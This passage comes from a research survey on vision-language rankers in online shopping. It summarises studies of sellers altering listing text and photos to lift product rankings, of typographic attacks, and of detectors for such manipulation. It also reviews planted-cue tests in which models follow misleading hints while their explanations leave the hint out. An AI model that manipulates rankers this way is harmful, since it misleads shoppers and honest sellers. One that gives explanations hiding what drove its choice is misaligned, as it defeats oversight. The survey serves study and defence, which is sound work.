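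The joint effect in Du and colleagues' study was 2.25 places, a normalized gain of 0.25. They describe only one ranking prompt and do not mention shuffling the products. Under other conditions, the effect could shrink as much as StealthRank's, or it could hold up better because much of it comes from the photo. Repeating the test with reworded requests and shuffled lists would show which.

The gain also depends on the ranker and the products. The general rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of the four models to manipulate. The method with feedback gained 0.32 on one dataset and 0.05 on another. Ten categories and one model are therefore too few to estimate how far a seller could move a product in general.

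### Finding the manipulated listings

Nimase and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system. They set the threshold so that it flagged 6% of unaltered descriptions. The judge then flagged every text from StealthRank, the weakest method in the table, but only 31% of the general rewrites. Restoring the original wording of the flagged rewrites reduced the gain from general rewriting only from 0.125 to 0.108. Among texts written with feedback from the ranker, the judge flagged 60% of those by one model and 22% of those by the other.

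*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, May 2026) focuses on listings written to persuade the ranker. Its detector uses a language model to score listings on five kinds of persuasion, such as unsupported appeals to authority and attacks on named competitors. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings of words and inflated relevance. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so a seller can appeal.

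The test of the detector covered 1,152 altered listings and web pages, half written as reasoned comparisons and half as customer reviews. The detector caught 89.6% of the comparisons and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On web pages, it caught only 50% of the comparisons and 77% of the reviews, lower rates than on products. It blocked 449 of the 467 alterations that had lifted an item into the top three. In a smaller test, paraphrasing every description before ranking blocked nearly as many, but pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

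A false-positive rate of 1.2% is still high for a large shop. If 1% of a million listings were manipulated, the detector would catch about 9,300 of the 10,000 manipulated listings but also flag about 11,900 honest ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. One of the researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses the system, so an independent test would be useful.

The detector also has a weakness that matters for Du and colleagues' method. Yu and colleagues ran it on 1,776 published StealthRank texts, and the persuasion score flagged none of them, because they don't argue for anything. The check for unnatural strings flagged 22%. This seems to conflict with the results from Nimase and colleagues' judge, which flagged all of its StealthRank texts, but that judge used a broader question and a looser threshold. A platform would probably need both kinds of check.

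None of these detectors examines photos, although in Du and colleagues' study, changing the photo moved products further than changing the text. A platform could rank each listing again with a slightly resized or recompressed photo and inspect the listings whose rank changes sharply. The product would look the same, so a large change would be suspicious, but none of the three studies tested whether this check would expose altered photos.

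## Conflicts between picture and text, and how the model settles them internally

When a listing's title and photo agree, a correct ranking doesn't show which of them the model used. In a conflict test, the title and photo support different answers, so the model's choice shows which one it followed. Suppose a listing is titled "red jacket" but its photo shows a blue one. If it ranks high for the query "red jacket", the model probably followed the title. A picture can also conflict with what the model learned in training, as a photo of a blue banana does.

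Knowing whether a model follows the picture or the text doesn't establish whether it is right, since a shop's title may contain a mistake or the seller may have uploaded the wrong photo. A conflict test can therefore measure faithful use only if the request specifies which source to follow or the researcher knows which one is correct.

### Asking for the picture or the caption

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired photos with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked four models of about 7 billion parameters either what the image showed or what the caption said. In almost every case, the models were less accurate than when they received only the source they were asked about. Most of their wrong answers came from the other source.

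The models differed in which source they favoured. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL named the picture's content correctly in 91.7% of conflicts on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photos, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so the model may rely more on the caption when the picture is unclear. If so, a shop can't assume a preference measured on sharp studio photos also holds for small, blurry ones.

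### Pictures that should change nothing

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (September 2026) had 13 VLM judges label sentences rather than rank items. Each of the 200 sentences contained a phrase with a figurative and a literal meaning, such as "kick the bucket", and the judges rated its use on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. They saw each sentence with a picture of the correct meaning, with a picture of the opposite meaning, and with no picture. The correct answer never depended on the picture, and the prompt told the judges to ignore it.

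Adding a matching picture changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Keeping the picture but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. The judges therefore violated invariance, but the rates don't measure whether they followed the pictures.

The study therefore also measured how often a label that differed between the two pictures had moved toward the meaning shown. A judge that ignored the pictures would not change its label between them. If the pictures only disturbed the labels at random, about half of the changed labels would move toward the meaning shown. The actual share was 37%, so changed labels moved against the picture more often than with it. The share was 28% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

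The study reports the same pattern for prompts that never mention the picture, which suggests that the pattern doesn't come only from judges overcorrecting when told to ignore it. Most of the changes were small. Among the seven judges that agreed best with people, 71% of the movement stayed on the same side of the line between figurative and literal.

These effects did not show up in average accuracy because the new errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54.4% of labels without a picture, 53.7% with a matching picture and 54.7% with a misleading one. Irrelevant photos could likewise reorder many product lists without changing the average NDCG, so testers should compare the rankings query by query.

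### A title printed on the photo

Text can also reach a model through the picture. In a typographic attack, someone places misleading words in an image, such as "leather" on a photo of a cloth bag, and the model's prediction follows the words. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal Product Retrieval in E-Commerce by Reversing Typographic Attacks*, used the same weakness to improve product search. They printed each product's title or description onto its photo. With five vision models, this improved retrieval of sneakers, handbags and trading cards, whether the system used images alone or combined them with text.

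The improvement suggests that the models read the printed words. It does not mean that they recognized the products better, because the added evidence was the shop's own text. A system that ranks "by image" may rank partly by reading. A researcher could separate reading from recognition by printing another product's title on the photo and checking whether the score matches the words or the object.

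Using text that appears in a photo is often legitimate. The "250 mL" on a bottle is relevant evidence, and a shop that blurred all text in its photos would lose it. But a title that the seller prints across the photo is only the seller's claim, even though it reaches the model as part of the picture. Printing titles on photos is therefore safer when the shop does it from checked catalogue data. Printed titles also complicate removal tests, because deleting the title field leaves the same words in the photo.

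### Answers about a picture that isn't there

A model can also answer a question about a picture when the picture is blank or shows something else. Researchers call this a mirage. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace it to the usual training loss, −log p(a | q, v), where a is the correct answer, q the question and v the image. Compared with the best model that uses the image, the best model that ignores it has a loss that is higher by

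I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose a question asks for the colour of a banana, and 95% of the bananas in the training photos are yellow and the rest green. A model that ignores the photos can reach an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0 for one that reads them perfectly. If four colours were equally common, the lowest average loss without using the photos would be 1.39, so the incentive to use them would be seven times as strong. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the model isn't taught to decline to answer them.

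In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. They trained the model to respond to the last three by saying that the image was blank or did not show what the question asked about. An earlier training stage had taught the model to match questions with their images.

Ten models were trained in 15 runs and tested on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models gave mirage answers to 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images. Afterwards, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%, and never for black images. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, as would happen if a shop listing showed the wrong jacket. These cases are also the hardest to grade. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 black images.

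The trained models also declined some valid images. The share ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs of one model that differed only in random seed, so a shop would have to test each trained copy. The examples with invalid images seem to account for most of the benefit, since training on general refusals did not have the same effect. The paper also proves that another loss, which contrasts right and wrong images, rules out models that ignore the image, but training with that loss barely changed the mirage rate.

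A yes/no reranker cannot abstain from scoring an item. If the photo in a jacket listing fails to load, the listing still gets a score, and a low score could mean either that the jacket is the wrong colour or that the model received no photo.

### Methods for looking inside

Conflict tests show whether the model followed the picture or the text, but not where in the model the other one lost its influence. Researchers look for that point in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer (the models in these studies have roughly 20 to 80 layers). The model computes its next word from the last token's activations in the final layer, so information from the image tokens has to reach that position to affect the answer. Attention heads, small components within each layer, move information between tokens.

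Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a piece of information. Researchers can train a small classifier on the activations, as Veikherman and colleagues did, or directly compare the activations for two image regions.

Activation patching tests whether information in a model's activations affects its answer. The researcher runs the model on a photo of a red jacket and saves the activations, then runs it on a photo of a blue jacket and replaces the activations at chosen tokens and layers with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", those activations influence it. If replacing the image tokens' activations changes the answer at layer 10 but not at layer 25, the model had already passed the colour to other tokens by layer 25.

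In a head intervention, the researcher multiplies one attention head's output by a number. A factor of 0 removes the head's contribution, and a factor of 10 amplifies it. If the model's answer changes, the head can affect it, although a factor of 10 may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Researchers have used these methods to investigate three explanations for a wrong answer. The model may never have encoded the visual detail. It may have encoded the detail too late, or in a form that its later layers can't use. Or the detail may have been available but influenced the answer less than the text or the model's priors did.

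### Details that are not encoded

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested whether weak vision explains VLMs' errors. They gave the same visual tasks to an image encoder alone and to a VLM that uses that encoder unchanged. To test the encoder alone, they compared its vectors directly for most tasks. For example, they picked the point in a second picture whose vector was most similar to that of a marked point in the first. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP and a VLM that uses it.

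| Task | CLIP alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match a point across two views | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Find the closer object | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Match art styles | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Find the different object | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

The encoder beat the VLM on every task. Art styles were the only task on which the VLM did much better with the picture than with a blank one. The information could still be read from most of the VLM's later layers, so the model had generally encoded it.

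The comparison favours the encoder somewhat, because the researchers chose a suitable way to read each answer from the encoder's vectors, while the VLM had to understand a written question. But tuning the prompt helped only a little. Training the language model on 5,000 examples of a task generally helped more than training the encoder or the projector, which suggests the main weakness is in how the language model uses the picture. The VLM in the table is built on a 2023 language model, but Fu and colleagues found similar drops in three more widely used VLMs.

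Poor encoding explains some errors. CLIP alone scored 29.5% on matching parts by function, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that most errors involve evidence that was encoded but not used, which leaves a minority for other causes. However, a weak encoder doesn't always cause failure. Takishita, Gala and colleagues found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that, despite CLIP's known limitations, its output contains meaning that a language model can read directly.

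Fine detail can also disappear before encoding. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested three models that shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. Blurring the full-size picture hardly affected their answers, because shrinking it removed most of the blur's effect. The same blur clearly affected the answers when applied after shrinking. The detail lost to the first blur had therefore contributed little to the answers. In a product photo, such a model could miss the small print that distinguishes a 200 mL bottle from a 250 mL one, and no change to its later layers could recover that print.

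### Details that arrive too late or in the wrong form

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* reports that replacing a thing's name with its picture halved the models' recall of facts about it. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested only people, landmarks, paintings and logos that each model could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of factual questions correctly when the question gave the name, but 27.6% when it referred to the picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%.

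Cohen and colleagues patched activations from one picture into the model's run on another to find out when the identity leaves the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 14 or earlier always made the model name the inserted subject, even when a company logo replaced an athlete. From about layer 20, the model usually named the original subject. They suggest that too few layers remain after that point to look up a fact. This fits the model's errors, since it often named the person in the photo when asked about that person's spouse.

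However, another of their experiments counts against a simple timing explanation. In two related models, they divided subjects into those the model could identify from early image activations and those that needed more processing. If time were the main problem, replacing the name with a picture should reduce accuracy much less for the early group. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for that group in both models, and by 15 and 17 points for the late group. As a share of accuracy with names, the loss was 41% and 44% for the early group and 44% and 50% for the late one, so early identification helped only slightly. The identity may be present early but not reach the question's tokens until later.

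In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same tasks in pictures and in text, such as counting objects in an image or words in a list. On average, the model components that mattered for the two versions overlapped by only 18%. The image tokens' activations resembled those for the equivalent text only in later layers, after the model had already passed information on to other tokens, so the researchers tried to make the image information available sooner.

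The researchers then copied the image tokens' late activations back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The same change usually helped text tasks less, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the researchers report the best of many layer combinations, and the average includes a 17.8-point gain for Pixtral-12B on judging a scene's mood. Without that result, the average would be about 3.7 points. Accuracy on factual recall, the task most like Cohen and colleagues', rose by at most 2.4 points.

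*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) adds weaker evidence from PaliGemma-3B. Attention to the image tokens was low in most layers and rose only near the end. Yet when the researchers disabled the 20 heads that attended most to the picture, the model still answered 68% of questions correctly, but the share of accurate captions fell from 83% to 66%. Late processing is also normal in models that answer correctly. In all eleven open models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested, the visual evidence reached the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers, whether or not the picture conflicted with expectations.

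The evidence is stronger for information in the wrong form. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to match a marked point, face or shape in one picture with one of four candidates in another. Some items, such as a bicycle pedal, a celebrity or a star, had familiar names, while others, such as a random squiggle, had none. The probe picked the candidate whose internal activations were most similar to those of the marked item. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the model scored on the better of its direct answer and its answer after written reasoning.

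| Model and task | Named: answer | Named: probe | Unnamed: answer | Unnamed: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, object parts | 65.3 | 68.6 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, faces | 85.2 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, shapes | 99.9 | 100 | 57.1 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, shapes | 91.8 | 98.5 | 42.9 | 89.3 |

For object parts and shapes, the model used much less of the available information when the item had no name, but the difference was small for faces. Written reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on unnamed shapes from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions. Teaching a model made-up names for the shapes improved its matching. Training it directly on matching improved it more and made it depend less on names, so the weakness seems to come from training rather than a fixed limit of the design.

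This study is the closest of these internal studies to item ranking, because the model has to find the candidate that looks most like a reference. A shopper might search with a photo of a jacket whose weave has no common name. The model could encode the weave and still choose a jacket with a different one, because both fit the description "grey wool".

### Details that lose to text or expectation

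Hua and colleagues found that the model still encoded information from the source it didn't follow. After the early layers, probes could recover both the picture's label and the caption's with high accuracy. In the last layers, other probes could detect almost perfectly whether the picture and caption agreed.

To measure which source was more prominent, the researchers grouped the activations into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the picture labels or the caption labels. In the final layer, accuracy correlated with how much better the clusters matched the requested source's labels than the other source's (r = 0.94). Some correlation is expected, because activations that close to the output largely reflect the answer the model is about to give. The head interventions are better evidence of a cause. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy in per cent when the researchers multiplied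 one head's output by 10.

| Head amplified | Asked about picture: Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 | Asked about caption: Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 44.5 | 92.3 | 98.1 |
| Picture head | 96.3 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 90.5 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 24.8 | 96.3 | 99.3 |

The router head promotes whichever source the question is about, so amplifying it helped with both kinds of question on Pascal VOC. The picture head promotes the picture regardless of the question. Amplifying it raised accuracy by 4.6 points on questions about the picture but lowered it by 31 points on questions about the caption. Making a ranker attend more to photos in general could likewise replace one modality preference with another.

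Expectations from training can also outweigh a picture. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 493 pictures of things in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and measured how much the activations differed between the unusual picture and an ordinary one. In eight of the ten models, the average difference when the model named the usual colour was within 10% of the average when it named the colour shown. Probes also recovered the colour about equally well in both cases, so poor encoding does not explain most of these errors.

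The patching result is less conclusive. Replacing the activations from a picture of a blue banana with those from a picture of a yellow one changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the colour shown to the usual colour. But "yellow" could be a correct reading of the inserted activations. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on the image tokens, not that an expectation overrode them.

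Larger models followed the picture more often in two of the three families tested at more than one size. The final layer favoured the colour shown for 58% of pictures in InternVL2 8B and 87% in InternVL2 26B, and for 75% in Qwen2-VL 7B and 96% in Qwen2-VL 72B. The figure for LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91%.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) looked for the heads that promote expected answers. In five models, disabling these heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on expectation, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the picture-based answers. This suggests that the models answer from the picture by default and that a limited set of heads overrides this default. The contrast depends partly on how the heads were chosen. When they were selected by changing the picture and keeping the prompt fixed, disabling them changed up to 40.6% of the picture-based answers.

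Vankadaru and DuTell measured what affects the outcome. They used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and kept only cases in which the model gave the expected answer when it had no picture. With the picture, the eleven open models followed it in 64% to 82% of cases. The researchers fitted

log-odds(picture wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

where τ is the picture's clarity, π is the strength of the expectation, and c is a constant. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31, so reducing the clarity to a tenth multiplies the picture's odds by 0.49. A picture that would have won 73% of the time would then win 57%. The effects of clarity and expectation simply added up. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation, however, so most of the outcome depends on something else about each case.

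The models generally responded to the relevant part of the picture. Turning the surprising object grey weakened the models' preference for the answer that matched the picture more than turning everything else grey did, and the difference was clear in ten of the eleven models. Turning an area of equal size elsewhere grey had almost no effect. Three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, gave the answer that matched the picture in 83% to 91% of cases when they saw only a crop of the object, compared with 30% to 51% when they saw a random crop of the same size. By this measure, current models use the relevant visual evidence, at least when asked about it directly.

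Restoring that evidence when the model overrides it is harder. Amplifying the 20 heads that contributed most to the picture's answer restored that answer in only 12% to 33% of the overridden cases. Sharpening the object or raising its contrast never increased the share of cases in which the model followed the picture by more than 0.8 points, and cropping the picture to the object lowered that share in eight of the nine open models tested. A seller with a clear photo of an unusual product therefore can't count on a sharper photo to correct the ranking.

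*Seeing but Not Believing* likewise found that models' deeper layers often attend to the right part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. Attention alone doesn't prove that the model extracted the relevant detail, so this is weaker evidence than probing or patching results.

### From answers to rankings

Nearly all of this internal evidence comes from question answering. A question such as "What colour is the jacket?" names the attribute, while a search query such as "jacket for heavy rain" leaves the model to work out which details matter. A reranker also outputs "yes" or an option's label, so attention heads that promote the word "blue" over "red" may play no part in its score. In retrievers that compare separate vectors, a score offset can produce a preference for text without any competition between heads.

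The same methods would work on a yes/no reranker. For the query "red jacket", a researcher could take a listing that shows a red jacket but doesn't name the colour in its title, and patch in the image activations from a photo of a blue one. The "yes" score should fall. If it doesn't, and a probe can't tell the two colours apart, the model never encoded the difference. If the probe can tell them apart, the model encodes the colour, but the information doesn't reach the score in time or in a usable form. The researcher would then add "red" to the title and repeat the test. If the score fell in the first test but stays high in the second, the title outweighs the photo.

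## Whether the stated reasons match what moved the choice

A ranker that writes out its list can also give a reason for each item. Reading these reasons is far easier than swapping photos or patching activations, but it is a useful check only if they match what influenced the ranking. Researchers test this by introducing an influence, measuring its effect on the answer, and checking whether it appears in the explanation.

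### The planted-cue test

The researcher starts with a question that the model answers correctly, then adds a cue that endorses a wrong answer. The cue may be a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" or a mark on the picture. The evidence for the right answer stays in place. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, define the possible outcomes. A model follows the cue if it gives the endorsed wrong answer, and resists it if it gives any other answer, even another wrong one. An explanation acknowledges the cue if it explicitly refers to it, including to reject it. A silent failure is an answer that follows the cue with an explanation that never mentions it, so

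silent failure rate = following rate × (1 − share of followed cues that the explanation names)

Suppose a model follows 80 of 100 cues and names 20 of those 80, which leaves 60 silent failures. That number would fall to 30 if the model followed only 40 cues and named 10, or if it still followed 80 but named 50. Only the first change would make the model harder to mislead.

### Which cues the models name

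Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, May 2025) planted cues in 100 questions about which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. Each question had one version with the cue favouring the right answer and another with it favouring the wrong answer. When a model's answer changed with the cue, they used GPT-4.1 to classify whether the written reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or left it out.

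Eight of the twelve models almost never named the cue, however much it affected their accuracy. The other four (QVQ, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, named cues much more often. These four named text hints and asterisks more often than the corresponding image cues, and hardly ever mentioned box thickness or object positions.

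Models mention some visual cues far more often than others, so being visual doesn't fully explain why a cue is left out. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, misleading backgrounds lowered their accuracy, and they named the background as a reason 41% to 94% of the time. When they judged whether celebrities were blond, they named gender, which is correlated with hair colour in that dataset, at most 1% of the time. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models name an influence when relying on it sounds reasonable. However, gender changed accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 7 to 64 for the background, so there was less influence of gender to report. If the suggestion is right, a ranker may say that it chose a jacket because a reviewer recommended it, but not because the jacket had the letter A or was at the top of the image.

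Some explanations revealed a problem without naming the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues call reasoning "inconsistent" when the model reasons towards the right answer and then switches at the end. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue opposed the right answer, so an auditor could treat them as a warning sign. They were less common with image cues, which models also name least often.

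### More acknowledgment, and more errors

Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether models that name cues more often also resist them better. They tested four open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the colours of polygons and of recoloured objects in everyday photos from COCO. For each model, they kept only the scenes it answered correctly without cues. They compared a misleading mark on the picture with the same mark plus a text hint suggesting the same wrong answer.

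| Task and model | Scenes | Followed: mark only | Followed: mark and text | Silent: mark only | Silent: mark and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 49 | 40 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 33 | 4 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| Photos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 | 57 | 19 | 49–50 |
| Photos, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
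| Photos, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Photos, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 | 24 | 7 | 23 |

With the text hint added, Qwen2.5-VL made five more errors on polygons, but its silent failures fell from 40 to 6. An auditor who counted only silent failures would conclude that the model had improved. Two of the other models show the same pattern on polygons, but on photos both kinds of failure became more common in all four models.

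The five extra errors are weaker evidence than the fall in silent failures. The 95% interval for the increase in errors runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but it includes zero after correction for all 24 comparisons in the study. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also chose this comparison as their main one in retrospect. The fall in silent failures is much too large to be due to chance, with an interval of 56 to 80 points.

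Most of the new acknowledgments name only the text. Qwen2.5-VL gave 49 wrong answers when both cues were present, and its explanations named only the text hint in 35 of them, only the mark in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. The explanations therefore left out the mark in 41 cases, although the mark alone had misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes. Some of these omissions may be accurate, because the text hint might have been enough to change the answer. The researchers also did not test whether the model could identify the marks when asked. Still, counting explanations that mention either cue would hide most of the cases where the mark was left out.

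Naming a cue is also weak evidence of whether the model resisted it. With both cues on polygons, Qwen3.5-9B named at least one cue in all 48 explanations, yet it followed the cues in 24 scenes and resisted them in the other 24. In 11 of 12 combinations of task and cue, models showed less resistance when their explanations named a cue. This pattern is fragile, since leaving out one model reverses the direction in six of the combinations.

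The researchers also tested three commercial models with both cues present. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 and didn't mention them in four. These questions ask which of two pictures is closer to a reference, so they resemble image ranking more than the colour questions do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and named them every time. On recoloured photos, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in none of 48 scenes and Claude Haiku 5.5 in two of 49. The runs used different settings and small samples, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they do show that a model from late 2026 still sometimes follows cues without mentioning them.

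### Asking for evidence first

A shop might try to get better reasons by telling the ranker to state its visual evidence and disclose any suggestions before it answers. In 40 polygon scenes, this instruction reduced Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures from six to zero, but the model still followed the cues in 39 of them. In 65 photo scenes, the instruction raised the share of followed cues from 83.1% to 95.4% and silent failures from 46 or 47 to 60. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three.

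Warning the model about the hint had a similar effect. When the text said the suggestion came from an earlier annotator and might be wrong, Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures on 49 polygon scenes fell from 39 to 5, but it still made 43 errors.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that none of these experiments isolates the effect of acknowledgment. Adding a text hint makes the misleading suggestion both stronger and easier to mention. The evidence-first prompt combines a request for evidence with a request for disclosure. A cleaner experiment would keep the cues the same and change only the instruction to disclose them.

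A stricter procedure may work better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had text-only judges write notes on each candidate, with quotations from the source, before any scoring. The judges had to base their scores on these notes and could not revise them. They report that this made the judges' choices and explanations markedly less sensitive to misleading labels. However, the candidates were summaries of a document, which is easier to quote than a picture.

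### Whether the explanation moves the answer

A written explanation can affect the answer that follows it, and researchers sometimes replace an explanation to see whether the answer changes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues show why this is hard to interpret. On 50 photos with both misleading cues, they inserted different texts just before Qwen2.5-VL's final answer:

| Text before the final answer | Correct answers of 50 |
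|---|---|
| The explanation the model wrote with the cues present | 3 |
| The explanation it wrote without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it gave without cues | 38 |
| The explanation written without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The bare answer helped more than the full explanation, and the explanation barely helped once the answer was removed. So the gain from 3 to 30 does not show that the model used the reasoning. It doesn't show that reasoning is useless either, because the explanations without answers were mostly generic remarks about how to approach the question.

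The researchers also took the activations at the point where the model was about to answer, inserted them into a text-only prompt, and measured the probability of the endorsed wrong option. Activations from runs with a misleading mark raised this probability by 38.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL, 8.3 for Qwen3.5 and 48.5 for InternVL3.5, compared with activations from the same scenes without the mark. For Qwen2.5-VL, the probability rose from 20.7% to 46.5% in 13 cases where the explanation had not mentioned the mark, and from 9.0% to 73.5% in four cases where it had.

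The mark had therefore changed the model's internal state even when the explanation didn't mention it. But the effect was clear only in the latest layers tested, and it closely matched the probabilities the model was about to produce. The transferred activations may contain only the upcoming answer, not its cause, so the experiment can't show that the model represented the mark as an influence but left it out of the explanation.

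### Testing the reason a model gives

Planted cues can reveal influences that an explanation omits. Researchers check the reasons an explanation does give by changing the things it cites. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* reports that the new answer and new explanation both fit the edited image after 44% (Gemma3-27B) to 60% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of edits, depending on the model. In one case, a model identified a racket by its strings and still cited the strings after an edit had replaced them with a solid surface. An unchanged answer can pass the test if other visible evidence supports it. The paper treats a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but a pass means only that the test detected no inconsistency. Even a failure is ambiguous, since a model that doesn't notice the edit will also fail.

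A ranking also implies reasons for placing the other items lower. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked language models to choose among four or six candidates with short text profiles. The models also had to name one candidate they had ruled out and the fact its profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence with that fact to the profile and asked again. If the stated reason had affected the choice, the model should now choose that candidate more often than after an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

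With four candidates and three models, the missing fact moved choices more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant in three other models or with six candidates. The clearest result was that, with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence attracted more choices when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. This effect did not depend on the content of the reason. A model may name the runner-up as the candidate it rejected, and a small change is enough to make a runner-up win. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the model said that a profile lacked a fact it contained.

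### Planted cues in comparisons and lists

No study from 2026 appears to have run a planted-cue test on ranked lists of multimodal items. In the closest work, judges compare two texts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to two answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' preferences changed.

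| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Explanations naming the date | Creative writing: shift | Explanations naming the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

A recent date can be a legitimate reason to trust a factual answer, so Qwen3-235B's frequent mentions of it are not necessarily signs of bias. The date is harder to justify as a reason for preferring a piece of creative writing, and there it almost disappeared from Qwen3-235B's explanations, although it moved the model's choices nearly as much as it did for factual answers. This fits the suggestion that the influences included in models' explanations are the ones that sound reasonable. All of these judges are old models by the standards of late 2026.

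Tapwal and colleagues defined their test for rankings of any length but ran it only on pairs of summaries. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tests shopping agents without relying on their explanations. It raises the price of the product with the cue until the agent chooses that product only half the time. If a $100 jacket with a "bestseller" badge reaches that point at $112 against an equal rival, the badge is worth $12 to the seller. This measures the badge's influence whether or not the agent would mention it, though the badge may also be reasonable evidence of quality.

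### Ten mops

In the mop example from the manipulation study by Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gave a reason for each mop's place in the ranking. The researchers prompted it to rank the ten mops "based on images and descriptions" before and after they altered the listing for HoMettler Microfiber Mop Pads. The table summarizes its reasons for four of the mops.

| Mop | Rank before | Stated reason | Rank after | Stated reason |
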